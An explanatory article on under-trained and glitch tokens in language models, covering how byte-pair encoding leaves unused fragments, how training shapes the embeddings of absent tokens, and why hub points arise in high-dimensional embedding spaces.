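# Embedding geometry as a sign of under-trained representations in language models

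## What is an under-trained representation?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It stores what it has learned as numbers, many of them grouped into vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of values that represent a word, part of a word or a more abstract feature. Training starts with random values and corrects them slightly after each batch of text. A representation is under-trained if it has received too few useful corrections for the model to handle it properly.

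The best-studied examples are vocabulary entries that rarely appeared in the training text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, note that these entries take up room that more frequent strings could use, can break applications when they appear in the input, and may help attackers bypass a model's safeguards. They can also cause subtler errors. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, give the example of "fortawesome", which is a single vocabulary entry. When asked about it, a model described a game about building forts. When asked about "fort awesome", with a space, it correctly described a library of icons.

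### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, word fragments, symbols or single bytes, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The models that Land and Bartolo examined have vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Tokens often include a leading space, which is why " SolidGoldMagikarp", the most famous problem string, has a space inside the quotation marks.

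Most tokenizers rely on byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words for machine translation. The procedure starts from single characters or, in many current systems, from the 256 possible bytes. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token throughout the sample, and counts again. Each round adds one token to the vocabulary, so developers set the vocabulary size by choosing the number of rounds.

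A toy example from Sennrich and colleagues uses a sample of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". One merge joins "l" and "o" into "lo", and the next joins "lo" and "w" into "low". Other merges form "er" at the ends of words. The tokenizer can then write "lower", which is not in the sample, as "low" plus "er". But "lo" stays in the vocabulary, even though every "lo" in the sample is now part of "low".

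### From tokens to vectors

Every token in the vocabulary has an input embedding, a row of a matrix that the model looks up when the token appears in its input. At each position, the model's layers combine the embeddings of the tokens so far into a hidden state h, which the model uses to predict the next token. Each token i also has an output embedding uᵢ, which is a row of the output matrix (also called the unembedding matrix or lm_head). The score of token i as the next token is the dot product uᵢ · h, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Another function then turns the scores into probabilities.

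Some models, including GPT-2, have tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. Tying matters because a token that never occurs in the training text gets no correction through the input lookup, but its output score still enters every prediction.

A few measurements describe the geometry of these vectors. The norm of a vector x, written ‖x‖, is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, (3, 4) has norm 5. The centroid of a set of vectors is their average, here usually the average of all the token embeddings in a model. The cosine distance between x and y, 1 − (x · y)/(‖x‖‖y‖), compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in straight-line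 distance, but their cosine distance is 0 because they point the same way.

### Fragments that merging leaves behind

Real vocabularies also contain unused fragments like "lo". Sennrich and colleagues had already found one in their own data, "safeguar", whose every occurrence had been merged into "safeguard". They mentioned it only in a footnote because no such fragment appeared when they tested their system.

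BPE produces these leftovers because it joins only two units at a time. If three units nearly always occur together, BPE must first merge two of them into a token, which loses most of its use once the next merge adds the third (Bostrom and Durrett, 2020, *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining*). Standard BPE never deletes that token. *An Analysis of BPE Vocabulary Trimming in Neural Machine Translation* (Cognetta and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Kentuc", an intermediate token in building "Kentucky". The order of the merges determines which fragment remains, and in the example in *BPE Gets Picky* (Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), it is "entucky". Its method detects such fragments by dividing the frequency of the pair about to merge by the frequency of the fragment. A ratio of 0.9 means that the merge will absorb nine out of ten occurrences of the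 fragment into the longer token.

A token's training depends on how often it remains in the text after the tokenizer has applied all its merges, which *Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) calls its final exposure. For example, "vironment" may be very frequent when BPE creates it, then almost vanish once "environment" becomes a token. Shao built tokenizers of 8,000 to 18,000 entries on English and Chinese text and found that 0.85% to 2.9% of the learned tokens fell below exposure thresholds set at 20% to 40% of the frequency of the last pair merged. These tokens were therefore scarce compared with their neighbours, but many were probably not rare in absolute terms.

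Counts from a larger corpus show how wide the gap can be. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " practition", " practitioner" and " practitioners". The forum post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports 13 cases of " practition", 9,942 of " practitioner" and 14,646 of " practitioners" in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The 13 cases of " practition" were mostly misspellings, words broken across lines, and oddities such as "practitioning".

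### How a Reddit username became a token

Leftover fragments arise even when developers make no mistakes. A vocabulary entry can also go unseen because developers built the tokenizer on one body of text and trained the model on another. The tokenizer's sample is usually smaller and ideally resembles the training data. If it does not, a string that is frequent in the sample can get its own token but never appear in training.

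" SolidGoldMagikarp" is the standard example. *SolidGoldMagikarp III Glitch Token Archaeology* (2023) traces it and other odd GPT-2 tokens, including " TheNitromeFan" and " davidjl" (cut short from davidjl123), to usernames on the "Hall of Counters". This leaderboard lists the most prolific users of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per post. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that davidjl123 had made 163,477 posts in the forum. Other strange tokens in the same vocabulary come from game logs and from the page code of online shops.

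GPT-2, however, was trained on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). A passage from that paper, reproduced in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*, explains that the pages were gathered by following links out of Reddit that had earned at least 3 karma, the site's voting score. Threads of bare numbers were unlikely to be included this way. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that " SolidGoldMagikarp" and its fragment "GoldMagikarp" each occur 0 times in OpenWebText. This mismatch is still inferred from traces on the web, and it does not fit every case equally well, since " petertodd", another notorious token, occurs 29 times in the same corpus. The post's author doubts that exclusion from the training data explains most such tokens.

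The consequence became public in early 2023, when ChatGPT, asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", answered "distribute". Willison shows GPT-4 similarly returning " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". These models can generally copy strings, usually including these ones when they are spelled out in smaller, familiar tokens.

Developers can import the mismatch by reusing another model's tokenizer. GPT-J and Phi-2 both use GPT-2's, and Land and Bartolo found more under-trained tokens in them than in GPT-2, probably because their training data differ more from the text used to train the tokenizer. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) reports that Meta took the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's. Very little text can also be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a code model, to one document that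 repeats a string of run-together Latin to illustrate long Java variable names.

Some vocabulary entries have almost no chance of being trained. Many vocabularies include all 256 byte values, but 13 of these never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text. Developers also add placeholder entries for later use. Both kinds are useful to researchers as examples of untrained entries.

### Exposure, geometry and behaviour

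"Under-trained" can refer to a token's exposure, geometry or behaviour. Exposure is how often the token occurred in the training data. Geometry is the state of its vector, especially whether training moved it much from its starting point. Behaviour is how the model responds to the token. The field's terms reflect these distinctions. An untrained token is known not to have occurred in the training data, while an under-trained token occurred too rarely for the model to handle it properly. A glitch token makes the model misbehave, whatever the token's training history.

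Low exposure, unusual geometry and bad behaviour often occur together, but not always. The geometry also depends on the training recipe, since the input embedding of an unseen token shrinks towards zero in some models and stays at its random starting length in others. Low exposure doesn't always lead to bad behaviour either. " SolidGoldMagikarp" has a count of 0 in the recreated GPT-2 data, but Land and Bartolo's tests confirmed it as a problem in GPT-J and Phi-2 and not in GPT-2. In the informal trials behind *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, "ortunately", with 14 occurrences, misbehaved in GPT-2, while " volunte", with 34, did not. Bad behaviour can also occur without low exposure. Jamba's weights show clearly that its special start-of-text marker was included in training. In Land and Bartolo's test, the model still gave the marker a probability of about one in a hundred million, presumably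 because it appears only in inputs and is never the right token to predict.

Whether a token appears to misbehave also depends on the test. Land and Bartolo use repetitive prompts that make an ordinary token very likely as the next word, and they count a token as confirmed as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on all of them. This test typically confirms 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Tang and colleagues ask a model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and they label it a glitch token if the model fails any of these tasks. By this definition, about 17% of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are glitch tokens. Language models often miscount letters, so many of those tokens may have had plenty of training.

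Researchers can use a model's weights alone to infer, from the geometry of its embeddings, how often a token appeared in training. They could check these inferences against token counts from the training data, but developers rarely publish the counts, so researchers tend to check against the model's behaviour instead. Good results on a behavioural check show that unusual vectors go with unusual outputs, but they do not establish that too little training is the cause. Researchers can test that directly only in models with open training data, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

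A detector's precision is the share of flagged tokens that are faulty, and its recall is the share of all faulty tokens that it flags. The base rate is the share of faulty tokens in the whole vocabulary, which is also the precision expected from flagging tokens at random. In Land and Bartolo's results for OLMo v1.7, for example, 191 of 49,575 tokens failed their behavioural test, a base rate of 0.39%. Of the 993 tokens that their weight-based ranking placed as most suspicious, 175 failed, which gives a precision of 18% and a recall of 92%.

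### The three candidate signs

Researchers have proposed a small norm, closeness to the centroid and hubness as geometric signs of under-training. A small norm means that the vector is near the origin, where every entry is zero. Closeness to the centroid means that it is near the average of all the token embeddings. Small norm and closeness to the centroid are separate properties, because the average need not be at the origin. If the embeddings tend to point in one direction, a vector of length zero is at distance ‖c‖ from the centroid c, which may be farther than many ordinary tokens are.

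Hubness is measured by k-occurrence, the number of other tokens that have a given token among their k nearest neighbours. Since each token has exactly k nearest neighbours, the average k-occurrence is always k, however the vectors are arranged. A hub is a token whose k-occurrence is far above k. With k = 10, a hub would be among the ten nearest neighbours of hundreds or thousands of other tokens.

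## What happens to a token's vector when the token never appears in training?

Training adjusts a model's weights by gradient descent. For each batch of text, the training program computes the loss, which measures the model's error, and the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. When a token never appears in the training text, its output embedding still receives a gradient at every position, but its input embedding, if the model stores it separately, receives none, so the two vectors can end up in very different states.

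### Output embeddings drift in a shared direction

At each position in the text, the softmax function turns the scores sᵢ = uᵢ · h, where h is the hidden state, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The standard loss, called cross-entropy, is −log pₜ, where t is the token that really comes next. Written out, it equals −sₜ + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The derivative of the second term with respect to sᵢ is pᵢ, and the first term adds −1 when i is the correct token. Since sᵢ = uᵢ · h, the gradient for the output embedding is this derivative times h:

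∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h, where yᵢ is 1 if i is the correct token and 0 otherwise

Gradient descent moves against the gradient. At each position it therefore pulls the correct token's vector towards h, by η(1 − pₜ)h, and pushes every other vector away from h, by ηpᵢh. A token that occurs in the text gets both kinds of correction, and its vector settles where they balance. An absent token gets only pushes. After T steps its vector is its starting value minus everything that has accumulated:

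uᵢ(T) = uᵢ(0) − η Σ pᵢ(τ) h(τ), summed over the steps τ = 1 to T

Training updates the vectors of all absent tokens using the same hidden states. If these vectors start short, the tokens also begin with nearly equal probabilities, about 1/V in a vocabulary of V tokens. Training then moves their vectors by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction, opposite to a weighted average of the hidden states. If hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, these updates would largely cancel, so a shared drift requires hidden states that favor some directions over others.

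The push on an absent token's vector is weak, and it weakens further as the token's score falls. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the token's starting probability is about 0.00002, so the push on it is about 50,000 times smaller than the pull on the correct token. Once its score has dropped by 10 relative to the others, its probability and the push are both about 22,000 times smaller than at the start. If the hidden state h never changed, the score would eventually fall only logarithmically with the number of training steps.

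Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, analysed what happens to the absent token's vector if training continues indefinitely with all other weights fixed. If some direction v has a negative dot product with every hidden state, each further step along v makes the token less likely in every context. The loss therefore keeps falling, and no vector of finite length minimises it. They also proved that such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the set of all their weighted averages) does not contain the origin.

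Many models apply layer normalisation just before the output matrix, which makes it almost certain that some direction lowers an absent token's score at every position. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a vector's entries to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies entry k by a learned scale gₖ and adds a learned bias bₖ. Dividing each entry of the result by gₖ and summing gives Σ bₖ/gₖ for any text, because the normalised entries sum to zero. The vector with entries 1/gₖ therefore has the same dot product with every hidden state. Unless that dot product is exactly zero, moving an absent token's vector along this direction or its opposite lowers the token's score equally at all positions. Land and Bartolo similarly interpret the common direction of untrained output embeddings as a learned constant that lets the model give very negative scores to tokens that are never correct. The algebra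 above requires the bias, however, and the Llama models, among others, use a normalisation without one. Their hidden states may still share a direction, but Gao and colleagues' proof does not guarantee it.

Rare tokens get output vectors much like those of absent tokens. Gao and colleagues split the loss for a rare token into a large part, from sentences without it, and a small share ε, from sentences that contain it. Under certain smoothness and convexity conditions, the squared distance between the token's best vector and the one it would have if it never occurred shrinks in proportion to ε. An output embedding near those of absent tokens may therefore belong to a token that appeared occasionally in training.

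### Untied input embeddings stay put or shrink

A token's input embedding receives gradient only from the positions where the token occurs. If the token never appears in training, this gradient is always zero, so the vector keeps its random starting value unless weight decay changes it.

A token vector's starting length depends on the scale the developer chooses. A vector with d random entries of standard deviation σ has a length of about σ√d. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, set σ to 1/√d, so every embedding in their models starts with a length of about 1. Trained input embeddings can stay near their starting length for a long time. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, examined an untied OLMo-1B model after 10,000 steps, or 20 billion tokens, and found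 input embeddings with lengths still tightly clustered around 0.8 to 1.0. At that stage, length alone would hardly separate absent tokens from trained ones.

Weight decay shrinks a vector x at every step, whether or not there is a gradient. In its common form, each step multiplies x by (1 − ηλ), where λ is the decay strength. After T steps, the fraction of the original length that remains is

(1 − ηλ)ᵀ ≈ exp(−ηλT)

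With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the vector's length. The vector keeps 74% of its length after 10,000 steps and about 5% (exp(−3)) after 100,000. Its length halves roughly every 23,000 steps.

These figures assume a constant learning rate. Developers usually lower it during training, and a smooth decline from 0.0003 to nearly zero halves the exponent, which leaves 22% of the length after 100,000 steps. The form of the decay has an even larger effect. Stollenwerk and colleagues multiply their output embeddings by (1 − λ) at each step, without the learning rate, and set λ to 0.0001. Applied to an absent input embedding, that rule would leave about 0.005% of its length after 100,000 steps. Land and Bartolo also found models in which the decay applies only to the rows that a batch uses, so the vectors of absent tokens do not shrink.

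Weight decay changes a vector's length but not its direction. Untrained input embeddings therefore shrink toward the origin but keep their random directions, so the straight-line distances between them approach zero while their cosine distances stay near 1. Untrained output embeddings, by contrast, come to point in the same direction.

Input-only tokens, such as Jamba's start-of-text marker, appear in the input but are never prediction targets. Their input embeddings therefore get many useful updates, but their output embeddings get only updates that lower the token's predicted probability, as happens with tokens that never appear in training.

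### What tying changes

In a model with tied input and output embeddings, each token has one vector, which receives the sum of the input and output gradients. The input gradient is zero for a token that never appears in training, so only the output gradient moves its vector. When a user later types the token, the model's first layer receives a vector that training shaped only to make the token an unlikely prediction.

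Tying is common where it saves a large share of the parameters. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that the two embedding matrices hold 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M but only about 9% in Pythia 2.8B. They also note that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters are tied and the larger ones are untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied.

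The output side also dominates the shared vectors of ordinary tokens. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied OLMo-1B with an untied version of the same architecture. After fitting the best linear map between each pair of matrices, they found that the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 to the untied output matrix and 0.525 to the untied input matrix. GPT-Neo and Pythia models gave the same ordering, with 0.637 for output and 0.507 for input. The two OLMo models differed in the version of their training data as well as in tying. But within the untied model alone, the output embeddings also changed direction more than the input embeddings. By step 20,000, their average cosine similarity to their starting values was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input embeddings. When the researchers scaled up the input gradients in a tied model, the shared matrix became less similar to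 an output matrix, which supports their view that unequal gradients cause the bias.

### What Adam changes

The update rules above assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same learning rate to every weight. Developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser instead. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε). The constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. For the untied input embedding of an absent token, m is zero, so Adam, like SGD, does not change the embedding.

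For an output embedding, dividing by √v largely cancels the size of the gradient. If one token's gradients are a thousand times smaller than another's but otherwise similar, its √v is also a thousand times smaller, and the two vectors move about equally far. An absent token's vector therefore keeps drifting long after the drift would have faded under SGD, until its gradients become so small that ε dominates the denominator.

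Adam also changes the direction of the drift because it scales the update to each entry of the vector separately. An entry moves by almost η per step if the hidden states nearly always have the same sign there, however small their values are, but it barely moves if their signs change often.

This rescaling also affects weight decay. Some training programs add λx to the gradient before Adam processes it, instead of shrinking the vector separately. For an absent token's input embedding, λx is then the whole gradient, and Adam magnifies it. At η = 0.0003, an entry of 0.02 would shrink almost to zero within a few hundred steps, rather than the tens of thousands it would take with separate shrinking.

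Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, measured v for the tokens of several models during training. On average, v was proportional to token frequency, with a factor of about 10⁻⁴, and a straight-line fit explained 85% of the variation. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, its √v is about 100 times smaller, and the same gradient moves its vector about 100 times as far. The proportionality cannot be exact for a token that never occurs, because its gradients are small but not zero. It still suggests that absent tokens have some of the highest effective learning rates in the vocabulary.

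### Competing explanations for the narrow cone

Researchers first noticed this drift through its effect on whole vocabularies. Gao and colleagues trained a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, to translate English into German with tied embeddings. Almost all pairs of token embeddings had positive cosine similarity, and in a two-dimensional projection the vectors formed a narrow cone to one side of the origin. They called this the representation degeneration problem and attributed it to low-frequency words, whose embeddings training pushes away from most hidden states, so that they end up close together. Adding a penalty on the average cosine similarity to the loss improved the translation score from 27.30 to 28.38 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language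 Modeling* that the degeneration can still occur with this penalty under certain conditions.

*Too Much in Common* (Biś, Podkorytov and Liu, 2021) describes the geometry more simply. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, it showed that the embeddings are spread almost evenly in all directions around their centroid, and that the cone appears mainly because the centroid has moved away from the origin. This shift is enough to make unrelated vectors look similar. If all vectors have the same length and the centroid's norm is 82% of that length, the average cosine similarity is 0.82², or about 0.67. The paper attributes the shift to a "common enemy effect", in which the vectors of all tokens except the correct one move away from the same hidden state at each position.

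Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk pointed out that this explanation is incomplete, because the pushes and the pull cancel. The gradients of all the output embeddings at one position add up to (Σpᵢ − 1)h, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The mean output embedding therefore doesn't change under SGD, even though individual vectors move a long way. It does move under Adam, which magnifies the pushes on rare tokens more than the pulls on frequent ones, so they no longer cancel.

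To test this, they built a variant called Coupled Adam, in which all token embeddings share the vocabulary's average v. They trained tied models with the GPT-2 architecture on OpenWebText, in three sizes and with three amounts of data, repeating each run three times. In the smallest model (125 million parameters), trained on 20 billion tokens, the norm of the mean embedding fell from 2.14 with standard Adam to 0.11 with Coupled Adam, or from 82% to 3% of the average embedding length. With SGD for the embeddings, the same model's norm was 0.01, as the theory predicts, but its loss was slightly worse (3.00, against 2.97 with Coupled Adam).

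Coupled Adam removed less of the shift in larger models. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, it only halved the norm of the mean embedding, from 0.96 to 0.49. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that the remaining shift comes from tying the input and output embeddings, since gradients from the input side need not cancel, but they did not test this. Tying cannot be the main cause of the shift under standard Adam, because Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg later found it in untied models too. In their experiments, with models of 16 to 221 million parameters, the shift became large at high learning rates, and weight decay did little to prevent it.

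In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested whether rare tokens cause embedding vectors to crowd to one side. They trained a six-layer Transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and divided its vocabulary into 30% frequent, 50% medium and 20% rare tokens. The rare tokens' vectors moved away from the main cluster first, and the others followed. The researchers then froze the rare vectors at their starting values and measured isotropy, which is 1 when vectors spread evenly around the origin and near 0 when they crowd to one side. Freezing raised isotropy from 0.293 to 0.739 for the whole vocabulary, and from 0.426 to 0.840 for the frequent tokens, which were still training normally. However, the model became much worse at predicting rare tokens, and their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 814 to 3,018.

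In a finer experiment, Yu and colleagues switched off separate parts of the gradient for rare tokens. Removing the part from positions where another rare token was correct changed the isotropy score very little, to 0.317. Removing the part from positions where a more common token was correct cut the perplexity of rare tokens almost tenfold. They then developed adaptive gradient gating, a training method that weakens such gradients more for tokens that have occurred less often recently. In a 24-layer model, it raised the isotropy score from 0.377 to 0.813 and left overall perplexity unchanged at 15.51. Its formula multiplies these gradients by zero for a token with no recent occurrences, so the output embedding of a token absent from training would stay at its starting value, without the shared drift that could reveal it.

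These explanations overlap more than the papers' different emphases suggest. Gao and colleagues' theorem shows why there is a direction in which the vectors of absent tokens can drift away, and the freezing experiment shows that rare tokens can pull the rest of the vocabulary's vectors along with them. The SGD and Coupled Adam runs are the best evidence on why the centroid moves, because they change only how the optimiser treats the embeddings, and the shift nearly vanishes. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk regard Yu and colleagues' result as consistent with theirs, because Adam magnifies the same gradients that the freezing removed.

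However, rare tokens do not fully explain why vectors crowd together inside a model. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports even stronger crowding in ByT5 and CANINE-c, which read and predict bytes or characters and so have no rare word fragments. The paper compares vectors that the models compute in their layers, so rare tokens could still be the cause of the shift in the embedding matrix.

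### Consequences for norm and centroid distance

The choice of optimiser can reverse the relation between a token's frequency and the length of its vector. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's smaller models, the correlation ranged from −0.47 to −0.66 with standard Adam, so rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors. With Coupled Adam, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.87. Their update rule for the embeddings has no weight decay. A search for the shortest vectors in the models trained with standard Adam could therefore find common tokens instead of untrained ones.

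A single correlation may obscure a more complicated curve, though, especially since a few very frequent tokens strongly affect the correlation. In OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that the norms of both tied and untied output embeddings rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then declined for the most common tokens.

In an untied model, the norm of an output embedding also depends on an offset shared by all the output embeddings, which doesn't affect the model's predictions. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg use the fact that subtracting the mean embedding μ from every output embedding changes all scores by the same amount, μ · h, where h is the final hidden state. The predictions stay the same because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Two models can therefore make identical predictions with output embeddings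 of quite different norms. A vector's distance from the centroid doesn't change when all the embeddings shift together, so it is a better-defined measurement on the output side.

It is still hard to predict whether an untrained output embedding will lie far from the centroid. Under SGD, the centroid stays near the origin and absent tokens move away from it. Under Adam, the centroid also moves, probably in much the same direction as the absent tokens, because rare tokens cause the shift. An absent token could then end up farther in that direction than the centroid or close to it, depending on how much of the vocabulary is rare.

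The table below applies the update rules to a token that never appears in training. "Small" and "large" compare its starting length, r, with the typical length of trained vectors, and c is the centroid. Decay applies to all rows, separately from the gradient. The output predictions assume that the hidden states share a direction and that training does not suppress the pushes. Land and Bartolo's detectors use the same two patterns: short input embeddings in untied models and a shared output direction in tied ones.

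| Vector of the absent token | Weight decay | Starting length | Predicted norm | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, untied | None | Small | Stays small | Near the origin, about ‖c‖ from the centroid |
| Input, untied | None | Large | Stays large | In a random direction, about √(r² + ‖c‖²) from the centroid |
| Input, untied | Yes | Small | Falls towards zero | At or near the origin, about ‖c‖ from the centroid |
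| Input, untied | Yes | Large | Falls by the same fraction, but may still be noticeable after a short training run | On a straight line from its starting point to the origin |
| Output, untied or tied | None | Small | Depends mainly on the drift, so it can exceed the starting length | In a tight group with other absent tokens, along the shared direction |
| Output, untied or tied | None | Large | Depends on both the starting vector and the drift | In a loose group, because the random starting vectors keep absent tokens apart |
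| Output, untied or tied | Yes | Small | Stays above zero, where the push balances the decay | In a tight group along the shared direction |
| Output, untied or tied | Yes | Large | Falls towards the same balance | Scattered at first, then closer to the shared direction as the random part decays |

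## Why do some points in high-dimensional space become neighbours of almost everything?

Weight decay can leave an untrained input embedding close to the origin. If the centre of the vocabulary is also near the origin, the token may become a near neighbour of thousands of others. But such hubs are common in high-dimensional spaces, even when the data is random, and language model embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

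### Distances become nearly equal

The squared distance between two points is a sum of squared differences, one for each of the d dimensions. Suppose the points have random, independent entries, and one squared difference has mean m and variance s². Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives the approximate behaviour of the distance when d is large:

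mean ≈ √(dm), standard deviation ≈ s/(2√m)

The mean distance grows with the number of dimensions but the standard deviation does not, so in high dimensions the distances vary little relative to their size. This effect is called distance concentration. For entries from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), m is 2 and s² is 8. In 3 dimensions, the average distance is about 2.3, with a standard deviation of 0.95. In 300 dimensions, the average is 24.5 and the standard deviation is still about 1. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plots a sample of 10,000 such distances, and in 300 dimensions none is below 20 and most are around 25.

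Lengths and angles concentrate as well. A standard normal vector in d dimensions has a length of about √d, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The cosine similarity of two independent vectors of this kind is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. The points therefore lie near the surface of a sphere, and the lines from its centre to almost any two of them are nearly at right angles.

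Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but that neighbour is only slightly closer than other points, and a little noise can change which point is nearest. A point that is systematically slightly closer to the others can then be among the nearest neighbours of a great many of them.

### How hubness grows with dimension

The average k-occurrence is always k, so if some points are on far more than k lists, others must be on fewer. Points on no list at all are called antihubs. The usual measure of this imbalance is the skewness of the k-occurrence counts Nₖ:

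skewness = average of (Nₖ − k)³ / σ³, where σ is the standard deviation of the counts

It is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few counts are much higher than the rest.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, generated sets of 10,000 random points and counted how many other points had each point among their five nearest neighbours. They also computed the rank correlation between this count and the point's distance from the mean of the data. A correlation of −1 would mean that a point closer to the mean always has a higher count.

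| Dimensions | Skewness, normal data | Correlation, normal data | Skewness, uniform data | Correlation, uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.118 | −0.053 | 0.121 | −0.018 |
| 20 | 2.055 | −0.877 | 1.541 | −0.803 |
| 100 | 19.210 | −0.874 | 5.445 | −0.865 |

In 3 dimensions, the counts looked much as they would if each point's five neighbours had been chosen at random. In 100 dimensions, the biggest hubs in the normal data appeared on hundreds of other points' neighbour lists. Between 20 and 100 dimensions, the correlation for normal data hardly changed while the skewness rose ninefold. The central points already had the highest counts in 20 dimensions, and the extra dimensions widened the gap between their counts and those of other points.

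### Why central points win

Let c be the centroid of a data set, x a point in it and q another point. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖x − q‖² = ‖x − c‖² + ‖q − c‖² − 2(x − c) · (q − c)

The last term averages to zero over all q, because the offsets from the centroid sum to zero. The average squared distance from x to the data is therefore r² + R², where r is the distance from x to the centroid and R² is the average squared distance from all points to the centroid. *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness* (Hara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of expansion to prove that, for any distribution, points closer to the centroid have a smaller average squared distance to the data.

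In few dimensions, the last term is large for many pairs. Two points on the same side of the data can be very close even when both are far from the centroid. In many dimensions, if the offsets are nearly orthogonal, the term is small for almost every pair. A point at radius r is then about √(r² + R²) from almost every typical point, while two typical points are about √2 R apart. With R = 1 and r = 0.1, the central point is about 1.005 from a typical point, and typical points are about 1.414 from each other.

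Random data rarely contain such a central point, but a point can become a neighbour of many others with a much smaller advantage. In 100-dimensional normal data, a typical point is about 10 from the centre. A point two standard deviations closer, at 8.6, is about 13.2 from a typical point, compared with 14.1 between two typical points. That difference is about one standard deviation of all the distances. A point's five nearest neighbours among 10,000 come from the extreme low end of those distances, where a shift of that size makes a point several times more likely to be among the five.

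The main theorem of Radovanović and colleagues shows how this advantage depends on dimension. It applies to two points in normally distributed data, neither farther from the centre than average, that each stay a fixed number of standard deviations from the average radius as dimensions are added. Beyond some number of dimensions, the more central point is closer to the data on average, and the gap between the two average distances keeps growing. For a point at the average radius and another two standard deviations closer in, their formula gives a gap of about 0.59 in 3 dimensions, 0.90 in 20 and 0.96 in 100.

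The gap grows too slowly to explain the rise in skewness by itself. As the dimension rises, points also have fewer neighbours closer than the centre. In 3 dimensions, 10,000 points are packed so densely that most have several neighbours much closer than the centre. In high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbours are farther away than the centre is. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) calculates the "crossover dimension" at which the two distances are equal for normal data. It rises with the number of points and falls as k increases.

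The theorem describes distances but does not predict k-occurrence counts. Radovanović and colleagues left that prediction for later work. Angiulli (2018), in *On the Behavior of Intrinsically High-Dimensional Spaces*, derived a formula for a given point's k-occurrence when the number of dimensions is large but finite.

The distance formula also shows when a central point is not a near neighbour. A central point is never much closer than R to a typical point, but two points at radius R are closer than R to each other if the cosine similarity of their offsets from the centroid is above 0.5. If a token has ten others that similar to it, the central point is not among its ten nearest neighbours. In a trained vocabulary, a central vector should therefore appear in the nearest-neighbour lists of tokens without many similar tokens.

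### Close to many points, in an almost empty region

Hubs are close to many points, yet the region around them is almost empty because high-dimensional space has very little volume near the centre. The volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to rᵈ⁻¹, so in 100 dimensions a shell at half the typical radius has about 6 × 10²⁹ times less volume than one at the full radius. The density of the normal distribution (probability per unit of volume) is about 2 × 10¹⁶ times higher at half the radius, which is far too little to make up for the smaller volume. The chance that a random point lies within half the typical radius is less than one in ten trillion.

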